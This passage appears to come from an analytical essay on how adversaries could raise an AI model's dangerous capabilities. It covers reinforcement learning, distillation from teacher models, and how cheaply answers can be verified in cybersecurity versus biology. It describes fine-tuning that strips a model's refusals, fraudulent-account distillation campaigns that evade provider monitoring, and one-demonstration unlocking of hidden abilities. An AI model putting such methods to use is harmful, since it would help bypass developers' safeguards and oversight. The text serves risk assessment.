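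The effect of task variety is harder to judge. Of the 48 questions that the second ProRL model gained, 39 were outside mathematics, in areas where its base model may have had less training and more left to learn. But ProRL changed the tasks, the length of training and the training method together, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

### What happens when every attempt fails

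Exploration matters because when every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gives them all a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, a group of 8 attempts has a 4% chance of containing at least one correct answer. That chance rises to 8% with 16 attempts and 92% with 512.

Training with a small group of attempts per prompt can also make correct answers that the model doesn't sample less likely, because rewarding one correct answer can take probability away from another. Liu and colleagues show that this effect shrinks as the number of attempts grows. When they raised the number of attempts per prompt from 16 to 512 for the ProRL model, whose progress had stalled after 3,000 steps, its scores began to rise again. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 to 32. It improved pass@128, but the base model still overtook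 the trained one.

A model whose scores start rising again has not necessarily gained new abilities, since it may instead be solving the same problems more reliably. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside exploration, training a model on its own correct answers mainly shifts probability among answers it already samples.

Even a little outside help can make a difference. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.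 The models became able to solve problems they couldn't solve before, but the teacher had supplied some of what they needed.

### Why zero successes don't show inability

The strength of the claim that a base model "never" solves a problem depends on how many attempts the model was given. If $n$ attempts all fail, the highest success rate still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is roughly $3/n$.

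| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% |

An adversary might be able to use even the ability in the last row. At a success rate of 0.018%, the model needs about 5,500 attempts to produce one correct answer. At the illustrative prices from the previous section, those attempts would cost about $60 if checked automatically and $275,000 if an expert read each one. What an adversary can get from a model therefore depends partly on the cost of checking its answers.

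Strozzi found that a success rate of zero could be misleading even in a simple artificial task. The model scored zero on some types of program only because the test included just three to five tasks of each type. With more tasks, it solved 5% to 38% of them. Before any self-training, it could also solve 25% to 50% of the tasks in some groups that needed longer programs than it had seen in training. A rise from zero on a few tasks is therefore weak evidence of a new ability.

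A model's score on a problem can also rise from zero by chance, without any training. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 attempts. An assessor who selects the problems that a base model failed should therefore give the same base model a second set of attempts, and count only the trained model's successes in excess of the base model's successes in that second set.

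More attempts also give an imperfect verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their results because some of their benchmarks check only the final answer.

### What reliability is worth to an adversary

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a task from 1% to 50% without teaching it anything new. If an adversary can check answers automatically, this saves very little, because the 100 attempts needed on average before training cost only a dollar at about a cent each. If an expert has to read each attempt for $50, the average cost of a correct answer falls from $5,000 to $100. An adversary who can't check the answers at all, or who gets only one try because a failure would attract attention, goes from almost certain failure to an even chance of success.

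The difference between the base model and the trained model grows when a task has many steps. A plan might have ten steps, each as difficult for the model as the graph-colouring problems that Wu and colleagues tested. If mistakes are independent and nobody can check the steps along the way, the base model would complete the plan about six times in ten billion, and the trained model would complete it 66% of the time. If the adversary can check each step and try again, the base model needs only about 83 attempts in total, and the trained model about 10. Amplification therefore matters most when checking is difficult, but this kind of training needs a verifier. An adversary could get around this by training on practice problems with known answers and then using the model on a real task where nobody can check the result.

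If training mostly amplifies abilities the model already has, an assessor with a good verifier can roughly estimate how much training could achieve by sampling the untrained model many times. This estimate will usually be too high. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the base model solved 69.1% of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts, but 450 steps of reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt score to only 28.3%. Sampling can also miss problems that the model could solve after training, such as the 48 questions that ProRL's second model gained.

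## What does a stronger model's output add, and who can get it?

A model that trains on its own correct answers must first produce them, and it may solve some problems only once in thousands of attempts, or never. In distillation, a stronger teacher model writes answers for the target model, called the student, or judges the student's attempts. How far distillation replaces an expert depends on how much of the teacher's ability the student learns and whether the adversary can use the teacher.

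### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest form of distillation is imitating the teacher's written answers. The adversary sends questions to the teacher, saves the replies and uses them to train the student with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Any customer has enough access to do this, but the replies are much more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, which commercial providers often don't show in full. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents, which are models that read and edit files until they have finished a programming task. Removing the teacher's reasoning from 4,200 examples and leaving only its actions lowered the student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, from 41% to 23%. The student had scored 24.4% before training.

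The student can also learn to match the teacher's token probabilities. A written answer shows only the token the teacher picked at each position, while the probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in 2025 by a company that sells fine-tuning services, points out that training on enough sampled answers leads to the same result on average, so the probabilities mainly reduce the number of examples needed. The adversary usually has to run the teacher to get all the probabilities, and the two models normally have to divide text into tokens in the same way.

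Finally, the teacher can score the student's own attempts. It can grade a whole attempt, like any other verifier, and this again needs only text. In *on-policy distillation*, it scores every token:

1. The student attempts a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and calculates, at each position, how likely it would have been to write the same token.
3. Each token gets the score $\log P_T - \log P_S$, where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave it.
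4. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely, and the student makes new attempts.

If the student gave a token a probability of 60%, the score is −3.0 when the teacher gives it 3% and +0.4 when the teacher gives it 90%. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, the answer to a question depends on ice cubes melting in a frying pan, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The words that began the mistaken reasoning got low scores, but the wrong final answer did not, because it followed predictably from the preceding text.

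A student that only imitates written answers never learns to recover from mistakes that the teacher doesn't make, so one early mistake can lead to many more. Using the teacher to score the student's own attempts avoids this. It also gives more feedback than marking each attempt right or wrong, which provides the same small amount of information however long the attempt is. The adversary needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which anyone running an open-weight teacher can calculate.

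### What the target model could not have found by itself

By the earlier calculation, the target model would need about a billion attempts to produce a correct answer worth 30 bits, while a teacher that solves the problem half the time would need about two. The adversary may not need to filter the teacher's answers, since training moves a model towards the accuracy of its training data. Answers from a teacher that is right 70% of the time should help a student that is right 20% of the time, though they will also pass on the teacher's mistakes.

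A teacher can also provide facts. Self-generated data can't reveal more about an unknown fact $F$ than the original weights $\theta$ and the prompts $x$ did. With a teacher, the limit on the trained weights $\theta'$ becomes

$$I(F;\theta') \le I(F;\theta,x,t),$$

where $t$ stands for everything the teacher wrote or scored. If the teacher learned a measurement from a paper that the target model never saw, its answers can pass the measurement on.

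Whether the student learns the fact depends on the form of distillation. Tang and Yang (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, using invented facts and an invented skill. The facts were 25 random tables, each assigning a digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only memorise them. The skill was combining several lookups in a branching calculation, where the model has to return to an earlier result after working out another one. The students knew 20 of the tables and could do calculations without branches. Some teachers also knew the other five tables, and some could also do branching calculations.

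After on-policy distillation, four small student models solved an average of 79.1% of branching calculations with structures they had never seen. Students whose teacher was a copy of themselves solved 0.7%. Facts transferred poorly. The students answered 13.1% of single lookups in the new tables and 0.5% of problems that needed a new table at every step. Results were similar on real questions, where the students gained 6.5 points in competition mathematics and none on recent facts.

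Tang and Yang traced the difference to the training objective. On-policy distillation usually minimises the *reverse* KL divergence, while training on the teacher's written answers corresponds to the *forward* one:

$$\text{forward} = \sum_v P_T(v)\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_v P_S(v)\log\frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)}.$$

Here $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. The forward version gives most weight to tokens that the teacher is likely to write, and the reverse version to tokens that the student is likely to write. Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 90%, the student gives it 0.1%, and a single wrong digit has the remaining probability in each case. One training step raises the log-odds of the right digit by 0.9 times the step size with the forward version, but by only 0.009 times the step size with the reverse version. With the reverse version,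 a student therefore learns very slowly to write something it would almost never have written. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward version, much of the factual transfer returned.

A failed attempt at on-policy distillation is therefore weak evidence for an assessor if the task depends on specialised facts. Training on the teacher's written answers first would be a fairer test.

Studies disagree about whether on-policy distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve. According to Tang and Yang, the developers of Qwen3 found that this distillation raised pass@64 in mathematics, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point did not. In other studies, the undistilled model caught up when both models had enough attempts.

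### What the student fails to pick up

Shen and colleagues describe a student's performance as largely bounded by its teacher's, with modest exceptions. The student's size can be a tighter limit. The study's two teachers scored 50.5% and 60.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and a student with 8 billion weights reached 31.7% with either. A student with 32 billion weights reached 46.6% after training on 16,000 examples from the weaker teacher and 47.1% after training on the same number from the stronger one. It needed about 25,000 examples from the stronger teacher to reach 49.5%.

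A higher benchmark score doesn't always make a better teacher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, performed about equally well on the benchmark. Trained on just under 5,000 examples, students of GLM-4.5-Air scored 38.5% and students of Claude scored 30.0%. Shen and colleagues suspect that GLM's longer, more detailed reasoning explains part of the gap. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, of two teachers with broadly comparable scores, the better one was the one whose reasoning was closer to the student's. It adds that a teacher must also offer something the student's training hasn't already covered.

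Student models can copy a teacher's manner without acquiring its knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab cites research from 2023 in which students picked up the style and confidence of commercial models but not necessarily their accuracy. Shen and colleagues noticed a harmless version of this in their own agent, which had learned to finish a task by calling a "submit" tool and kept trying to call it in software that didn't have one. An assessor who grades a distilled model's answers by how expert they sound may grade them far too high.

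The effect of the teacher's mistakes is less clear. In the programming experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a training set that was half wrong produced about half the gain. Shen and colleagues, using up to 7,400 examples, found no statistically significant difference between checked and unchecked ones. However, their unchecked examples were not necessarily wrong, since the check only compared two versions of the same change. Even a failed repair can show a student how to search through a large program and edit the right file, which may be most of what it needs early on. Shen and colleagues expect correctness to matter more once a student has learned this, but couldn't test it. I would be surprised if their result held for tasks such as learning the quantities in a laboratory procedure, where the details are what the student must learn.

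Training a model on new material can also damage its other abilities. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that better immediate accuracy can come with a narrower range of solutions and weaker existing skills. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, the model's score on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing in ordinary chat data limited the damage. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought the document score to 41% and the instruction-following score to 83%. An adversary who has the target model's weights can likewise use the original model as the teacher.

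### A thousand examples, and where they came from

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition for strong high-school students, Qwen's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers made the model continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. The Gemini model scored 60%. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 7 processor-hours, which would cost about $14 at the $2 an hour that Shen and colleagues assume.

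Choosing the examples took much more work. The team collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer all of them. After removing failed requests and badly formatted questions, they had 51,581 left. Two Qwen models then attempted the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each attempt with a reference solution. The team dropped every question that either Qwen model could solve, which left 24,496. They made the final selection from across 50 subjects, favouring questions on which Gemini had reasoned at length.

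| Training set | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| None | 26.7% |
| 1,000 examples spread evenly across subjects | 26.7% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% |
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% |

Each test question is worth 3.3 points, so the model trained on the selected set answered four more questions correctly than the one trained on the random set, and one fewer than the one trained on the full set. Training on the full set took 394 processor-hours, or about $790. Selection therefore saved less than $800 of computing, and it didn't reduce the use of the teacher model, because Gemini had already answered every question in the full set. A team could reduce that use by filtering out the easy questions first. Still, an assessor who reports only the 1,000 selected examples leaves out most of what the teacher model supplied.

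In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1% on the AIME. They started with tens of millions of problems and used increasingly strong models to remove those that were too easy. They compare their result with the 6.5% scored by an earlier model trained on about a hundred times as much data. Their own model did not start from 6.5%, so the difference overstates the effect of the 817 examples.

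Both teams think their examples brought out reasoning the models had already learned. In *s1*, only 53.6% of the teacher's solutions were correct, which supports this view, since wrong answers can still show how to work through a hard problem. Ye and colleagues say their method requires rich knowledge from the original training, which makes mathematics a favourable case.

### Paying for scores instead of answers

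On-policy distillation can take much less computing than the alternatives once a student model has learned the basics. Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers and scored 60% on the AIME. Training it on scores for its own attempts at about 77,000 more prompts raised this to 70%. By the company's estimate, reaching 70% with written answers alone would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing. The lower figure excludes the computing needed to produce the written answers.

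The company also quotes results from Qwen's developers. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 processor-hours to reach 67.6%, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 to reach 74.4%. At $2 per processor-hour, reinforcement learning would cost about $36,000 and distillation about $3,600. Neither figure includes the cost of creating the teacher.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the trained model back into the original. The student matched the trained model using 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning had. Most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy, and a student only has to copy the strategy that the search found. One well-funded group could therefore pay for the search, and many others could copy the result if they had access to the trained model.

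A similar student model nearly matched its teacher after training on a single mathematics problem. The student attempted the problem 5,120 times, and the teacher scored every token. Counting prompts would put the outside data at one example, even though the teacher gave feedback on thousands of pages of work.

The method is also becoming easier to use. Fu, Huang and colleagues say it is increasingly common in training reasoning models and agents. In *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), LMSYS announced public software for the method and tested it on a single machine with eight processors. The student model learned to reason more briefly, as its teacher did, and kept its performance.

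### Specialised coding agents on a small budget

Shen and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, wanted a cheap way to specialise an open-weight model in one codebase (the complete source code of a piece of software). Their method has the teacher invent its own tasks:

1. The teacher gets the codebase, a randomly chosen function and a vague complaint about it, and makes a change.
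2. It writes up the change as a request of the kind that programmers file.
3. Starting again from the original code, it sees only the request and tries to make the same change.
4. A program measures how many lines of the first change the second one reproduces.

Nobody has to write a solution or a test suite. The researchers used GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 examples for each of three codebases.

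| Codebase | Specialised student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2% | 51.2% |
| Sympy | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| Sphinx | 37.1% | 43.5% |

The student scored slightly higher than the teacher on two of the three codebases, but those leads are within the variation between runs. When both models could work with twice as much text at once, the teacher was ahead on all three. The codebases are public, so they were probably in the student's original training data, and a private one might be harder to learn.

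Shen and colleagues put the cost of specialising in one codebase at about $1,300. For general coding, 400 examples costing $75 raised the student's score from 24.4% to 33.5%, and 16,000 examples costing about $3,000 raised it to 46.6%. They report the cost of writing examples separately from the cost of training on them.

| Teacher | Writing one example | Training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, paid access (with an older method) | $0.47 | $0.06 |
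| GLM-4.6, paid access | $0.11 | $0.06 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, paid access | $0.04 | $0.06 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, on rented processors | $0.13 | $0.06 |

These prices leave out examples that the researchers generated but didn't use. For each codebase, they produced between 46,000 and 54,000 examples and trained on 8,000. At 13 cents each, all of them would cost $6,000 to $7,000. Many of the unused examples were too long for the student, and the team also filtered out some with very large edits. The full cost of a specialised agent is therefore probably between $1,300 and several thousand dollars, which a small group could still afford.

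### Which teachers an adversary can use

| Teacher | Written answers | Token probabilities | Can the provider cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes, including the reasoning | Yes | No |
| Commercial | Yes, often without the full reasoning | Limited or none | Yes |
| Unreleased | Only for the developer and those it admits | Only for the developer and those it admits | Yes |

Open-weight teacher models allow every form of distillation, and no provider sees the questions sent to them. The main obstacle is hardware. GLM-4.5-Air runs on eight H100 processors, or on two if compressed.

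A commercial teacher model may be stronger, but its provider can refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict using their models' outputs to train competing systems. Research published in January 2026 found that safeguards on a teacher model do not fully prevent a student model from learning hazardous skills from it.

Most adversaries can't get unreleased models unless someone steals the weights, but developers can use them in their own assessments, along with less restricted versions of their public models. A developer's choice of teacher model (OpenAI, for example, used o3 as a source of synthetic data about biology) therefore affects how well the assessment represents what an outsider could do.

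### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's outputs to improve their own models, in violation of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly sought help with coding, reasoning and software tool use. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which made it a verifier for reinforcement learning. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

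Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, from April to June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology-policy group SCSP, puts the total at 44.8 million or more. It cautions that these are Anthropic's own allegations, and that Chinese models' progress doesn't by itself show how much they gained from distillation.

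Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that the practice is legal and common in other countries too. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for a Qwen model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

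Anthropic's countermeasures include software that looks for suspicious patterns of use, stricter checks on certain types of account, and sharing information with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. Some evidence suggests that such measures work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites one unnamed source as saying that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. New American restrictions on computing power may delay the model further.

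Z.AI also made the open-weight teachers that Shen and colleagues used. If safeguards on American models slow companies like Z.AI, they may also delay the next generation of free teachers. But a slowdown at a company training a flagship model doesn't show that an adversary would find it hard to get a few thousand answers. The 59,029 answers behind *s1* amount to about 0.4% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

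### What a weaker student adds

An adversary who can download the teacher may have no reason to distill it into a weaker model. Suppose the target model scores 20% on a dangerous task, and 45% after distillation from an open-weight teacher that scores 50%. The 45% mostly reflects the teacher's capability. The adversary would do better to use the teacher directly, so withholding the target model would prevent little.

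A student can matter much more when its teacher is a commercial model. If the best freely available model scores 30% and the provider blocks dangerous requests, a student that scores 45% gives the adversary something new. The student also keeps working after the provider closes the adversary's account, and nobody monitors what the adversary asks it. Anthropic argues, in a related point about national security, that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

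Even if the teacher is free, the student might be cheaper to run. The 32-billion-weight agent that Shen and colleagues built needs one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while its teacher needs several. Renting the extra processors would probably not be the main difficulty for most adversaries planning something serious.

It would be more worrying if the two models were good at different things. The target model might know a lot of biology but plan badly, while a free teacher plans well but knows little biology. Tang and Yang found that students could apply a newly learned skill to facts they already knew. Their teachers also knew those facts, so the experiment doesn't show that a less knowledgeable teacher would work as well. If one did, the student could outperform both models, and comparing the target model with the teacher beforehand would not reveal this.

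An assessor can check how much of a distilled student's performance comes from its teacher by giving the same tasks to the original target model, the teacher and the student. If the student clearly beats a freely available teacher, that is evidence that the target model contributed something of its own. The assessor should give the teacher the same tools and number of attempts as the student, because a teacher tested below its full ability would make the student look more dangerous by comparison.

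One objection to such comparisons is that they can excuse a gradual increase in risk. If every developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the best free one, each release adds little, but after ten releases adversaries may have much more capable models than before. A developer can use the comparison to judge how much a particular release adds, but also needs a limit on the total capability it is willing to make available.

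## In which dangerous fields can answers be checked cheaply?

Synthetic training examples have to be checked for correctness, whether the target model or a stronger teacher model writes them. In cybersecurity, a computer can often do this in seconds. In biology, the only conclusive test of a laboratory procedure may be to carry it out, which takes trained people, equipment and sometimes weeks. OpenAI's 2025 study of its open-weight model gpt-oss covered both fields and shows how much this difference matters to an assessor who wants to use synthetic data.

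### Security challenges and laboratory protocols

Much security training uses *capture-the-flag* challenges, or CTFs. The organiser hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and anyone who breaks in can read it. The verifier only has to compare the submitted text with the flag. A random guess almost never matches, so the verifier accepts very few wrong answers even when the model rarely succeeds. Designing a challenge takes skill, but the organiser can then use it to check any number of attempts.

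*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that, when the flag is the only check, nobody examines how the model got it before the attempt becomes a training example. A model that copied the flag from an online solution would still pass.

Some security tasks need a more careful check. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a model has to reproduce a specific software flaw, using a public collection of tens of thousands of flaws that people had already confirmed. A large program can crash for many reasons, so the verifier has to distinguish that flaw from unrelated ones. The developers compared each crash with a record of the known flaw rather than using a language model as the judge, because the language model gave different verdicts on the same attempt.

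Biology tests usually compare the model's answer with one that an expert wrote. For TroubleshootingBench, a test OpenAI built for the gpt-oss study, biologists with PhDs wrote out more than 100 protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) that they had used and that weren't available online. They wrote three questions about each protocol, based on a step that someone might get wrong. After quality checks, 52 protocols and 156 questions remained. Twelve experts then answered one question per protocol to provide a human baseline. The answer key covers only those 156 questions, so it can't be used to check whether a model's new protocol would work.

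Checking whether a protocol works would take an experiment. If a model writes a working protocol one time in twenty and each test takes three weeks, a laboratory that runs one test at a time would need 60 weeks on average to find one correct example. It could run several tests at once, but would still have to pay for all of them. An experiment might also fail because the person running it made a mistake, so the laboratory would sometimes reject a correct protocol.

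Synthetic data can replace much more of the experts' work in security than in biology. Security experts can do most of their work once, when they build the challenges, and a computer can then check as many examples as the model produces. In biology, each new example may need an expert or a laboratory to check it.

How easily answers can be checked also varies within each field. Some biology is done entirely on computers, where results are easier to check. In security, a practice challenge can show that a model broke in, but not that a real defender would have missed it.

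### The adversary that OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could collect specialised data and do a lot of further training, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion weights, and called the process *malicious fine-tuning*.

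The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

The biology data included public sets of questions about biology and chemistry, as well as internal sets, one of which covered practical laboratory knowledge and was built by OpenAI with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The team added data from the training of Deep Research, OpenAI's web research tool, because earlier work had found that web access greatly improved scores on biology tests. The team also made a synthetic dataset for debugging protocols, the skill on which early versions were furthest behind experts.

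Wallace and colleagues read the result as an upper bound on the help a novice could get, because a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of these datasets. But they also describe the data as fairly small and incomplete, so a group with better specialists might get further.

### Errors with a known answer

To build the synthetic dataset, the researchers had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet. They then trained gpt-oss to find the errors. This is a form of reverse construction, in which the inserted error is the known answer.

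The method relies on working protocols that people have already written. If the original contains a mistake, gpt-oss could be penalised for pointing it out. An inserted change may also be harmless, which would train the model to report a problem that doesn't exist. Even if every label is correct, the errors a language model generates may differ from those people make in a laboratory. Many laboratory errors involve physical technique, which written protocols often leave out.

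The dataset therefore makes it easy for a model to practice finding errors, but it can't be used to verify a new protocol. An adversary who trained a model this way would still need to check its advice by other means before relying on it.

### What the training achieved

The table compares the fine-tuned biology model with o3, experts and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). For the two tests of finding faults in protocols, the expert baseline is the 80th-percentile expert score.

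| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile | Worse | Clearly better |

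The model scored above the expert baseline on long written answers, where the original model had scored zero because it refused every question. It remained below the experts on both protocol tests, despite being trained on the synthetic dataset. Wallace and colleagues report no results for training without that dataset, so its contribution is unknown.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available. But the researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other open models, so the comparison may exaggerate what gpt-oss added.

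For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for testing. They let the model browse the web but blocked sites containing solutions and any page that showed the right flag. Its score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

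Supervised fine-tuning didn't improve the score either. The team collected attempts by an earlier version of o3 and kept only the successful ones, which combines distillation with an automatic filter. They also tried a version of the data that gpt-oss had rewritten in its own words to make the examples easier to imitate.

Easy-to-check answers clearly weren't enough by themselves. Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw came from the model mismanaging its time, misusing its tools or giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks of this kind, so 264 more challenges may have added little.

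The researchers also estimated what repeated attempts could achieve. The usual pass@k formula assumes independent attempts, but a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. They therefore used

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the success rate on one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that resemble one another. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. From the scores they had, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An adversary could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but on a live system they might attract attention.

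### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to comment on the method before it finished the study. One was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR's table lists eight as implemented and another as partly addressed.

The synthetic protocol dataset came from this review. METR had advised OpenAI to fine-tune on biology data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA. That test had become especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which the earlier o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline. A model that passed it too might have reached OpenAI's "High" capability level, which calls for stronger safeguards. METR also asked for further checks on the test, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version because an earlier one had overestimated their performance.

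OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for the High level. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't disclose them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than experts at debugging protocols, but not how much better it would have had to do to change OpenAI's decision.

METR's review was also limited in scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. These limits would have ruled out any proposal to test many new protocols in a laboratory. METR reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

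### Security agents trained on generated examples

Other teams have had more success with synthetic security data, mostly with models that started out weaker. Researchers at Amazon and Monash University published two such projects. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 9,464 simulated attempts at security challenges, which a model generated without access to a working system. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used only 486 attempts, all of which had captured the flag in a real environment.

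Both projects fine-tuned the same Qwen3 models and tested them on 323 challenges from three benchmarks. The table gives the average share of challenges each model solved in a single attempt.

| Model | Before | 9,464 simulated attempts | 486 execution-checked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| 14 billion weights | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| 32 billion weights | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

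The execution-checked dataset had about a twentieth as many examples as the larger dataset, but it produced 87% of the larger dataset's gain for the biggest model and around 60% for the other two. This suggests that running the challenges made each example more useful, but the datasets also differed in their challenges and in how the models produced the attempts. A fair test would compare equal numbers of checked and unchecked attempts at the same challenges.

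The gains were also uneven. After training on the checked examples, the largest model solved about 32 more of the 323 challenges, and half of those came from the benchmark for high-school students. Its score on university-level challenges rose from 4.7% to 10.4%.

Cyber-Zero's simulated attempts came from 6,188 public write-ups in which contestants explain how they solved a challenge. The write-ups already contained the solution and evidence that it worked, so Cyber-Zero did not need a running system. Published laboratory protocols play a similar role in biology, but far fewer people can repeat the experiment to check the instructions.

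Later work has used more data. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on 164,269 attempts checked by execution produced average gains of 23.76% on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, and 10.49% on capture-the-flag challenges. Higher scores on such benchmarks may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) uses a security task chosen because a program could verify success, but ten of its twelve test scenarios involved types of weakness that also appeared in training.

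### When the developer has removed the facts

A developer can make a model harder to misuse by removing dangerous material from its original training data, a method called *pretraining data filtering*. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading developers do this in a basic form. An adversary then has to get the missing facts from another source, because the model's own outputs can't supply them.

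O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured how much outside data it takes to restore knowledge filtered out of a model's training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter removed around 8% of documents. They tested the models on biology questions that are harmless but related to biological threats, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

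The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after the original training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge at all. By contrast, Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one demonstration to unlock a hidden ability. Restoring removed facts therefore looks much more like teaching than elicitation.

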